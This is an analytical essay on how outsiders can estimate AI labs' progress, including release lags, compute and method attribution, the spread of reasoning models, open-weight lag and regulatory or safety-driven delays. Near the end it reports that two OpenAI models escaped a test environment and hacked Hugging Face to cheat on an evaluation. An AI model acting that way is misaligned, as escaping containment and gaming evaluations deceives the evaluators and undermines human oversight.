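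A shared breakthrough should put several labs above their own earlier trend lines at about the same time, by more than the error bars. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days apart and people described both as a new generation, but only Mythos Preview was ahead of its lab's trend, by about five months. GPT-5.5 scored 8.2 points more than GPT-5 after eight and a half months, while OpenAI's trend of 14 points a year would have added 9.9.

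## Finding out whether a new method, more computing or longer reasoning produced the step

When a model scores well above its lab's trend, the score doesn't show why. The lab may have used more training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It may have found a better training method or better data. Or the model may do more computing for each answer, usually by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it replies. The cause matters when explaining a cluster of launches, because another lab can adopt a new method within weeks but may not have the chips for a much bigger training run.

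### What outsiders can measure

Longer reasoning is the easiest of the three to test for, because many models let users choose how long they reason. An outsider can run the old and new models at several settings and plot each score against the number of tokens written. If the new model's points continue the old model's curve to the right, the gain comes from longer reasoning. If they lie above the old curve at the same length, the model itself is better.

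When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Roughly a hundredfold increase in computing per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and roughly a hundredfold increase in the computing spent on reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The charts have no numbers on their horizontal axes, so the hundredfold figures come from the spacing of the marks. Longer answers would have helped much less without reinforcement learning, which taught the model to make good use of them. Any division of a reasoning model's improvement between method and length is therefore partly arbitrary.

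Each lab also defines its own reasoning settings, so "high" can mean very different lengths of reasoning in two models. Epoch AI's index doesn't help here, since it gives GPT-5.5 the same score on "low" as on "xhigh".

When a model's token count hasn't been published, the cost of running it on a set of tests can be used to make a rough estimate. Taboga lists what it cost to run the Artificial Analysis tests on several models. Dividing each bill by the model's output price gives the maximum number of tokens it could have written. Kimi K3's bill was $2,437 and its output price was $15 per million tokens, which gives a maximum of 162 million. The real figure was about 130 million, because part of the bill paid for input. The same calculation gives at most 113 million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and 150 million for Claude Opus 4.8. If output made up a similar share of both bills, Fable 5 wrote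 about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 and still scored higher, so longer answers probably don't explain its lead. Each of its tokens may have taken more computing, though, which this method can't measure.

Price is an unreliable guide to a model's size, even though bigger models cost more to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, which matched o1 on mathematics and science. Much of that 27-fold difference probably reflects OpenAI's months without a competitor.

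A comment under *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* tries to separate the cost of running Claude Mythos Preview from its price. Large models use only some of their parameters, called the active ones, for each token. With a trillion active parameters, reading a million tokens would take one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 11 minutes and cost about 65 cents. After allowing for profit and the inefficiency of answering customers quickly, the commenter arrives at a price of $2.60. Anthropic charged $25, which could mean a very large markup on a model with a trillion active parameters or an ordinary markup on one with ten trillion. The commenter rules out ten trillion because a model that big wouldn't have suited the training compute labs had in late 2025.

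Speed is also hard to interpret. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion total parameters, was the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, at 33 tokens a second, as one would expect of a very large model. But Fable 5 ran faster than the cheaper Opus 4.8, at 73 tokens a second compared with 58. Newer chips, or fewer customers sharing each chip, could make a larger model faster than a smaller one.

Some outsiders instead estimate a model's size from the memory of the chips that run it. A model is much cheaper to run if it fits in the memory of one tightly linked group of chips. A commenter under Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) applies this to Claude Opus 4. Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra groups have 6 terabytes of memory, so if half of it holds the model, at one byte per parameter, there is room for 3 trillion parameters. Storing each parameter in half a byte would double that. A lab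 can also spread a model across several groups, as DeepSeek does, if it accepts slower and more expensive service. People in that thread used the same reasoning to estimate that GPT-5 has anywhere from 300 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

Technical reports would settle much of this if closed labs still disclosed their training compute, but most don't. Epoch AI's data lacks compute figures for nearly all the closed models released between December 2025 and May 2026, and it marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that when a lab discloses nothing, estimators use the hardware and training time, the cost, or the model's benchmark scores. An estimate based on benchmark scores can't show whether more compute produced a step, because it infers the compute from the scores.

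Even the rough figures show that compute doesn't determine the score. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its figure for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 2.6 points higher.

Open-weight models are the best evidence on methods, because some of their developers also publish how they trained the models and what it cost. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek says the computing for that stage cost about $294,000, against $5.6 million for V3. Epoch AI estimates that the updated R1 of May 2025 took about a fifth more training compute in total than V3, and scores it 9 points higher. That is more than half a year of progress at the usual pace, so more training compute can't have been the main cause. The new training method, and the long answers it made worthwhile, must account for most of the gain. DeepSeek's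 cost figures are self-reported and leave out earlier research and experiments, and Taboga notes that they were doubted in later analyses. The evidence also covers only DeepSeek's models, so it is indirect evidence about what OpenAI did.

### How reasoning models spread

In November 2023, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* cited two unnamed people who said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) named the project, Q*, and repeated the suggestion that it had contributed to Sam Altman's brief dismissal.

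Outsiders knew little about OpenAI's Q\* beyond its name and a report that it did well at grade-school mathematics. *Possible OpenAI's Q\* breakthrough* collected guesses about what it was. The most popular was that Q\* combined Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each possible action, with A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. The post compared this to Google DeepMind's work on giving its Gemini models the kind of search used by AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and noted that academics had been exploring similar ideas for some time.

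The guesses about reinforcement learning and about mathematics as the testing ground were right. The guess about search has less support. OpenAI has never published enough detail about o1's training to rule search out, but the methods that rivals later described didn't need it.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Buck treats Q* as an early form of o1 and concludes that OpenAI kept the work secret for ten months. Outsiders now had scores and the two charts, though OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning. Many concluded that labs had found a way to improve models without a much larger pretraining run. That was correct for about a year, because labs had used so little compute on reinforcement learning that they could multiply it without adding much to the total. By July 2025, however, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute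 as pretraining, so the new method had become another way to use more compute.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January. Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline over the next eighteen months. People also concluded, correctly, that OpenAI's method was within reach of a much smaller lab.

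But DeepSeek took less than 130 days, since it had already shown a preview called R1-Lite in November. Other labs were also close behind OpenAI.

| Date | Reasoning model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek R1-Lite (preview) | 69 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
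| 17 February 2025 | xAI Grok 3 | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 194 |

### Copied, rediscovered or already known

DeepSeek probably rediscovered the method after o1 showed that it worked. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't train on it. Outsiders can't rule out that DeepSeek used o1's final answers or the outputs of OpenAI's other models. But DeepSeek also described a version called R1-Zero that learned to reason from rewards alone, without worked examples to imitate.

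At about $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, or about six days on a thousand chips. So a lab that knew the approach was worth pursuing could have tried it many times between September and January.

Google seems to have relied more on prior knowledge, since DeepMind had already worked on similar ideas and Google released an experimental model in December 2024, before DeepSeek published its method. Anthropic's case is less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 35 days after R1, which left little time to copy the method, train a flagship model and test it, so Anthropic was probably already working on one. But it had been able to study o1's results for more than five months. The clearest copying came later, among Chinese companies that had a published method to follow. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* describes how R1 set off a wave of open-weight releases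 by these companies.

This fits what Buck heard, that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already had the technique. Those competitors knew the ingredients but don't seem to have known how well the combination worked.

### Why separate labs arrive together

Sociologists have long argued that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 inventions and discoveries made this way, including calculus. They thought that once a culture has the necessary parts, someone will put them together, and often several people will. Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that this is the usual pattern in science. He thought many discoveries made by one person would have been made by others too, had they not dropped the problem when they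 read that someone had solved it.

AI labs should make the same discoveries independently even more often than the scientists Merton studied, because a lab that keeps its results secret doesn't stop others from working on the same problem. In 2023 every large lab had language models, reinforcement learning and plenty of mathematics problems with answers a computer could check. Moonshot and DeepSeek later released reasoning models on the same day.

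A list of discoveries made independently more than once doesn't show how many other discoveries were made only once, and two inventions on the list may be less alike than their shared name suggests. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have worked independently of each other, but both had seen o1, and knowing that an expensive experiment will succeed is a large part of what a follower needs.

Labs can also improve together because, for example, they draw on the same published paper, and from outside this can look like a shared breakthrough. In 2022, Google researchers described how asking a model to write out its steps improves its answers, and any lab could build on that. Some labs may also know a paper's contents before publication, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Chinchilla scaling laws.

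New chips are another common cause. When hardware with more linked memory arrives, several labs can move to larger models in the same season without sharing any technique. The commenter who estimated the size of Opus 4 expected Mythos Preview to suit Google's latest chips, and expected OpenAI's "Spud", later named GPT-5.5, to suit Nvidia's newest racks. Elon Musk said around the same time that xAI was training models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters. If new chips are the cause, many labs' new models should get larger at about the same time, and their release dates should follow chip deliveries more closely than any rival's launch.

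People also carry knowledge between labs. Labs hire from one another, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Buck writes that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that friends at one lab are often a source of gossip about another. Outsiders can rarely tell when knowledge leaked in these ways.

Labs may also buy the same training material. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes a market in reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. A few leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments, and follower labs, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. Two labs that train on the same environments should improve at the same skills, one later than the other, even if neither knows anything about the other's methods.

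Distillation differs from all of these because it transfers a model's abilities but not the method that produced them. It also can't explain two models that come out in the same week, because it needs the leader's outputs.

### Mythos Preview, an unclear case

Mythos Preview put Anthropic about five months ahead of its own trend, and Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead in cybersecurity. Unlike R1, it has no published training recipe and no earlier version of known size for comparison. Anthropic sold it as a new tier above Opus, at five times the price of Opus 4.6. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), which its author calls highly speculative, suggests that it was the first of a generation of models with 10 trillion or more parameters. It also suggests that new chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google had made models of this size practical to train and sell.

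Guesses about its training compute centre on 10²⁷ FLOP. The commenter under Greenblatt's post shows how to get there:

1. A leading lab had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing power in late 2025, for research and customers together. Suppose 300 megawatts went to one training run.
2. That much power runs about 300,000 Trainium 2 chips or 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, either of which can do about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
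3. Three months at 40% of full speed gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This calculation estimates how much computing a leading lab could manage. It uses nothing specific to Mythos Preview, and the commenter applies the same figure to Spud. The inputs are also uncertain. Assuming 150 megawatts for two months at 30% of full speed gives 3 × 10²⁶, while 600 megawatts for four months at 50% gives 4 × 10²⁷, thirteen times as much.

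Even a precise figure for Mythos Preview's training compute wouldn't explain the step, because Epoch AI has no figure for Opus 4.6 to compare it with. At the field's long-run rate of growth in training compute, a large model from early 2026 would use about 10²⁷ FLOP anyway, only twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was released nine months earlier.

Other evidence points to a change in method. Greenblatt guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress in general, although an average is weak evidence about one unusual model. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. That implies at least one advance besides more computing, though the research may have been about how to train a bigger model.

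The models that followed fit either explanation. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and stayed on the old trend, so whatever produced the gain had not reached Anthropic's cheaper line by then. In July, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5's score at a fifth of the price Anthropic had asked for Mythos Preview, which suggests that size was not essential. But Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on the larger model's outputs, in which case size mattered a great deal and distillation passed on the benefit. Mythos Preview was probably both bigger and better trained, and nothing public shows how much each contributed.

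### How long a method stays secret

Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, which suggests that labs can't keep important methods to themselves for years. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

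The researcher Sebastian Raschka uses a simpler rule, which HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は* explains. Raschka counts the days from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score as an open model to the release of the open model's weights, using one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index. By this rule, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December 2026, because no better open model had replaced it.

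Others have measured the lag with different tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Mozilla's technology chief described the report as partly advocacy for open models. *How far behind are open models* is the analysis that compared public and private benchmarks.

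| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| NDTV, on the UK AI Security Institute | General level of performance, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | METR time horizons, data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
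| HeadTopics, on Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The sources disagree about whether the gap is closing. The UK institute found that it was, whereas *How far behind are open models* found that it was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. This disagreement could easily come from the choice of tests, so the trend is much less certain than the rough size of the lag, which is months on every measure.

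Most lags between one lab's release and a rival's matching release don't show how long a method stays secret. R1's lag supports an estimate of about four months, because R1 came 130 days after the launch of o1-preview and used the same kind of method. Kimi K3 came 95 days after the launch of GPT-5.5, but this shows only that Moonshot reached the same score, perhaps by a different route.

Distillation is the main reason to doubt the conclusion. A lab that trains on a rival's answers can match the rival's score without learning how the rival got there. Buck thinks that developers of open-weight models probably used a great deal of distillation, so their scores understate how far behind their own methods are. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies within a week of Kimi K3's release. According to Interconnects,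 people give distillation too much weight and neglect the trade in training environments. Bought environments create much the same doubt about secrecy, because they can also raise a follower's score without revealing the leader's method.

A shortage of chips has the opposite effect, since a follower can know a method but lack the compute to use it fully. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, yet it scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Moonshot either had very efficient methods of its own or got a lot of help from other models' outputs.

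All these measurements also start from a public launch, so they leave out the time a closed lab spent using the method privately. The first reports of Q* came about 14 months before DeepSeek-R1. If Q* was an early form of o1, nobody outside OpenAI could use the model for nearly ten of those months.

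## Estimating how long a model existed before the public saw it

Labs seldom publish the date a model was ready, but two or three of the other dates they disclose are often enough to put limits on its release lag.

The time between the end of pretraining and launch must be shorter than the time between the model's knowledge cutoff and launch, since a lab can't finish pretraining before it has collected the data. It is usually much shorter, because pretraining alone can take months, as Amodei said in a 2024 interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

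Any evidence that someone was using a working model before launch gives a minimum for its age at launch. The evidence might be an early announcement, a trial customer's report or a leaked menu entry.

Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5's cutoff as May 2026 and launched the model on 24 July, so pretraining ended at most 84 days before launch. This limit assumes that the cutoff describes the pretraining data. If it instead reflects newer material added in post-training, pretraining may have ended earlier. If the "Honeycomb" model that appeared in Cursor on 8 July was Opus 5, a working version existed at least 16 days before launch.

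### Which date to count from

The estimated lag between a model's creation and its release can vary widely depending on whether an observer counts from the end of pretraining, the end of post-training or the first internal use. GPT-4's lag is about seven months if counted from the end of pretraining, but only days if counted from the version that OpenAI tested just before launch.

A lab may start using a model internally before post-training ends, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave staff what it called the first early version on 24 February 2026, and used a later, final snapshot for most of the tests in the system card of 7 April. The finished version was therefore less than 42 days old when outsiders heard about it. Anthropic had already seen early signs of very strong capabilities during training, which prompted the 24-hour review before internal use.

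The right starting date depends on the question. The end of pretraining best indicates when a lab succeeded in training a large model, and the first internal use best indicates when that model could begin to help with research. The end of post-training helps show whether a lab is holding back a finished product.

| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Launch, March 2023 | About 7 months |
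| o1 | First reports of Q\*, November 2023 | o1-preview, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, January to April 2024 | Launch, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | Training, January to April 2024 | Launch, October 2024 | 6 to 9 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | System card and partner access, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
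| Mythos-class models in general | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Launch of Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | Between its data cutoff in May and 8 July 2026 | Launch, 24 July 2026 | 16 to 84 days |

The lags in the table seem to have been getting shorter, but they are measured from different kinds of date, so they can't establish a trend.

The figure for o1 is measured from a November 2023 press report about Q\*. OpenAI researchers must have been working on Q\* before the leak, so the method was more than ten months old when OpenAI released o1. But Q\* was probably still a research prototype in November 2023, and OpenAI may have finished o1 much later.

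The Sonnet figures come from January 2025, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. That period is longer than the release lag because it includes the months after customers first got access in June 2024. Willison calculated from the remark that the training took place roughly between January and April 2024. Amodei didn't specify whether he meant the June or October version. If Anthropic made the October version by giving the same pretrained model more post-training, the pretrained model was six to nine months old by then, though the product built on it may have been new.

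Willison also noticed that Sonnet's output gives its training cutoff as April 2024, which is odd if training began in January. If that cutoff is right, pretraining ended in April at the earliest, less than three months before the June launch. That makes the lower end of the range more likely, although models' answers about themselves are sometimes wrong.

The two rows for Mythos measure different things. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The summary of Constantin (2026), *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, rounded the wait up to four months. But Anthropic described the June model as a new one, so the 105 days are how long the public waited for that level of ability. Mythos Preview never had a general release,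 and any average lag that leaves out such models will be too short.

### What insiders learn early

Disclosed dates exist for only a few models, so another approach is to estimate how much sooner people inside a lab learn things. In a May 2026 Redwood Research post that also discusses GPT-4's lag, Buck Shlegeris and Anders tried to express this advantage in months. Shlegeris, who drafted the post, imagined choosing between a job at a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic and a crystal ball that showed everything Shlegeris would otherwise learn some months later. For learning things that help make AI go well, Shlegeris judged the two equally useful if the crystal ball saw about 2.5 months ahead. Lab employees whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar median answer.

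The estimate combines three kinds of knowledge. Buck ranks knowledge of safety practice first, because outsiders know very little about how labs train a model's character or combine safety training with reinforcement learning for skills. Knowledge of what new models can do comes second. Staff had a long head start on GPT-4 and o1, but labs now tend to release models soon after they finish testing them. Buck ranks knowledge of training methods last, since outsiders can learn much of what matters about those methods from open-weight models.

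Two other things keep the number small. Employees learn mostly about their own company, and even there some information stays within particular teams. Buck thinks a technical employee probably closes more than half the gap in knowledge between a well-informed outsider and the chief executive. Insiders can also misjudge their own products, as OpenAI's staff did with the public reaction to ChatGPT.

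The 2.5-month figure covers information that is useful for safety and leaves out the benefit of working with the models themselves, so it does not measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It also starts from what Buck knows, and Buck constantly talks to lab researchers and sometimes hears what sound like leaks. Someone who reads only launch announcements is further behind. Buck is not very sure of the number and would like someone to run a proper survey.

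Buck expects the advantage to shrink in the near term, but thinks it could later grow a great deal if AI speeds up research at one lab so much that rivals no longer push it to release. Labs may also sell more finished applications, such as research assistants, that show users little about how the underlying model works. Knowing something two months early would also be worth more than it is now, because more would happen in two months. Laws could reduce the advantage. California's SB 53 already requires labs to report to a state office every three months on risks from models they use internally, though those reports do not necessarily become public.

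Part of this reasoning has become less secure since May. Buck treated Mythos Preview as a mild exception to fast release because Anthropic published the model's test results soon after staff began using it. By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of its newest models.

### From a lag to a gap

A release lag is a length of time. Multiplying it by the lab's rate of progress gives the capability gap:

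gap = lag × pace

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.7 points a year on its version of the Epoch index. At that pace, a two-month lag between completing a model and releasing it leaves the public 15.7 × 2/12 = 2.6 points behind the lab. If the lab doubles its pace and keeps the same lag, the gap becomes 5.2 points. Completion and release dates alone would not reveal this change, because the lag would still be two months.

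The pace in the formula has to be the lab's current pace, which outsiders learn only after the lag has passed. Suppose the lab's pace doubles on 1 January. Until 1 March, the public receives models that the lab finished before the change, so public scores keep rising at the old rate. At the end of February, an outsider would calculate a gap of 2.6 points when the real gap was about 5.2.

There is some evidence that progress has sped up. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. At those rates, a two-month lag implies a gap of 3.4 to 7.9 points.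 This conversion assumes that faster progress shows up as index points, which Anthropic's published scores don't yet confirm. They rose about 3 points between April and September 2026, whereas the historical rate would have added about 6.

The assumed rate of progress matters even without a speedup. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, but Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. Two months of progress is 2.3 points at the first rate and 1 point at the second.

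When capability grows exponentially, a constant lag between internal and public models produces a growing gap in capability, even if the growth rate never changes. If METR's time horizons double every three months, a model two months ahead has a horizon about 1.6 times as long. When the best public model can do 16-hour tasks, the internal one can do 25-hour tasks, a difference of 9 hours. Three months later, the horizons are 32 and 51 hours, a difference of 19 hours.

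Open-weight models allow a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, which at 14 points a year predicts a gap of 4.7 points, well short of the 8 it measured. The stricter six-month lag predicts 7. The formula works reasonably well, but a loose definition of the lag can make the answer wrong by nearly half.

The result is also an average, because labs finish models at intervals. The average number of finished models awaiting release is the lag divided by the time between launches. At Anthropic's 2026 average of one launch every 29 days, a 42-day lag would mean that about one and a half models were waiting. With a 14-day lag, the lab would have a finished, unreleased model only about half the time, and just after a launch it might have nothing better than the model it had released.

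### Delays that have nothing to do with research

A lag can grow because of laws, governments, safety precautions or a shortage of chips, none of which reveals how good the model is.

The best data on release delays concern Europe. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), researchers at the policy institute GovAI looked at 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Using public sources to find the most likely reason, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law on training with personal data. Nine others had a different main cause, such as limited computing power, poor support for a language or an unfinished product. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed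 any release, though its rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period.

Companies differed a great deal. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU. Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus, then the top model on Epoch AI's index, through its web app in the EU, although developers there could use it through the API from the first day. An analyst who dated models by their release in the EU app would have added more than two months to Anthropic's lag. The study measures delays only from the American launch, so it can't show how long any model existed before then.

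GovAI's researchers found no publicly released model that companies delayed in or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited national security concerns without defining them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, and restored them on 1 July. A release list still gives 9 June for Fable 5, but most customers had it for three days and then lost it for nineteen. Counting from February to 1 July, when lasting access began, gives 127 days instead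 of 105.

Lawfare reported in October that a separate executive order, also from June, asked labs to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited who could use GPT-5.6. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*, by the time the model became widely available on 9 July, the only important question about a new model had been whether the administration would let anyone use it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out the same day. If officials hold up several labs' models and then clear them together, the releases will cluster for reasons unrelated to research or competition. It is unknown whether that happened on 9 July, and labs sometimes launch on the same day by chance.

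Labs also delay models by choice. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out several delays at Anthropic. They affect different stages, so they have different effects on what outsiders can measure:

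| Anthropic's delay | Effect on release lag | Effect on capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model starts at least six weeks late | None, because the launch moves later too | None, or a smaller gap if older models keep reaching the public |
| No general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse | Longer | Larger, if research continues |
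| Restricted staff use of one frontier model during testing | Longer from the end of training, but not from the first full internal use | Little direct effect |
| A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | None | Slightly smaller, if research slows |

Press coverage sometimes confused the delay to pretraining with the pause on releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to the public release of the company's latest model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly reported that the six weeks apply to the start of pretraining. The delay therefore affects a model that doesn't exist yet, while the pause on releases has no end date.

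Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At Anthropic's old pace, six weeks of progress adds 1.8 points, too little for an outsider to detect in one model's score. The effect on research may be smaller still. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the late start delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the real delay is slightly longer. In the same model, 14-day waits throughout would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

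Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results don't independently confirm each other. They attribute the small effect to researchers continuing to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

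ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that holding models back before release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside a lab. It does leave Chinese labs with fewer new models to learn from, so the true gap between the leaders and their followers may stay the same or widen. But during a pause on releases, the gap outsiders measure between public models would probably shrink, because the best public model would not improve while followers caught up with it.

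### Reading a long silence

Some long gaps between launches are due to chance. If Anthropic launched at random, once every 29 days on average, each gap would have a 5% chance of lasting 87 days or more. With 13 launches a year, the chance of at least one such gap would be about even. Real schedules are more regular, so a three-month gap would be unusual, but it wouldn't prove that something had happened inside the company.

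Two gaps in releases in 2024 had quite different explanations. OpenAI released nothing that used its new method between the reports of Q\* and September 2024, and it turned out to have a major advance. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 that year, but by November Amodei would say only that it would come out "at some point". Rumours claimed that Anthropic had finished the model and was using it to train Sonnet. Amodei later denied that any larger model was used to train 3.5 Sonnet, but that doesn't settle whether Opus 3.5 existed. Anthropic never released a model with that name, and its next Opus was Opus 4, in May 2025.

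The Decoder treated the missing Opus as part of an industry-wide slowdown, citing reports of disappointing results at OpenAI and Google. Commentators took slow launches as evidence of slow research, but the following month OpenAI announced o3, one of the largest improvements of the period.

A period without launches is a reason to widen the error bars on a lab's lead, not evidence that the lead is large. After three months without a launch, a lab's best internal model could be no better than its last public one if the work has gone badly, 3.9 points better at Anthropic's old pace, or 7.9 points better at twice that pace. We can't tell from the gap alone which of these is most likely.

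Other evidence can narrow the range. If trial customers already have the model, the lab has probably finished most of the work, and the remaining delay is more likely due to safeguards, permission or chips. If the lab keeps launching cheaper models, its research hasn't stopped, though it may be holding back its best model or having trouble with it. Once the new model is out, a knowledge cutoff many months before launch suggests that the lab had the model for some time before releasing it, while a recent cutoff suggests that the lab started late or had to train again.

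Steady launches don't rule out a delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had planned to start the postponed pretraining run. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Because pretraining takes months and post-training follows it, the effect on launches may not appear until well into 2027. If Anthropic then goes six weeks longer than usual without a release, the late start will be enough to explain the gap without supposing that the company is hiding a breakthrough.

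## Weighing company statements, leaks, results and legal disclosures

Launch dates and silences don't show precisely how far a lab's internal work is ahead of its public releases. Company statements, staff leaks, results from unreleased models and legal filings can all narrow the estimate, but some deserve more trust than others, depending partly on how hard they would be to fake and who gains if people believe them.

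| Evidence, strongest first | How hard it is to fake | Who gains if people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that outsiders can check | Very hard, though a lab can misdescribe how it got the proof | The lab, through publicity |
| A share prospectus | Easy to write, but a false one exposes the company to lawsuits | The company selling the shares |
| Measurements that a lab publishes | Easy to slant by choosing the test, risky to invent because staff would know | The lab, which may want to look strong to customers or weak to regulators |
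| Accounts from many anonymous employees | Hard for one person to invent, but many people can share a mistake | Staff who want the company to change course |
| An executive's remark in an interview | Easy, because the words are usually vague | Usually the company |

Evidence that embarrasses its source normally deserves more weight. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that OpenAI has admitted two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Few companies would invent such an admission. But warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its capabilities, a habit that Tech Trenches traces back to 2019.

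### "Not that far ahead"

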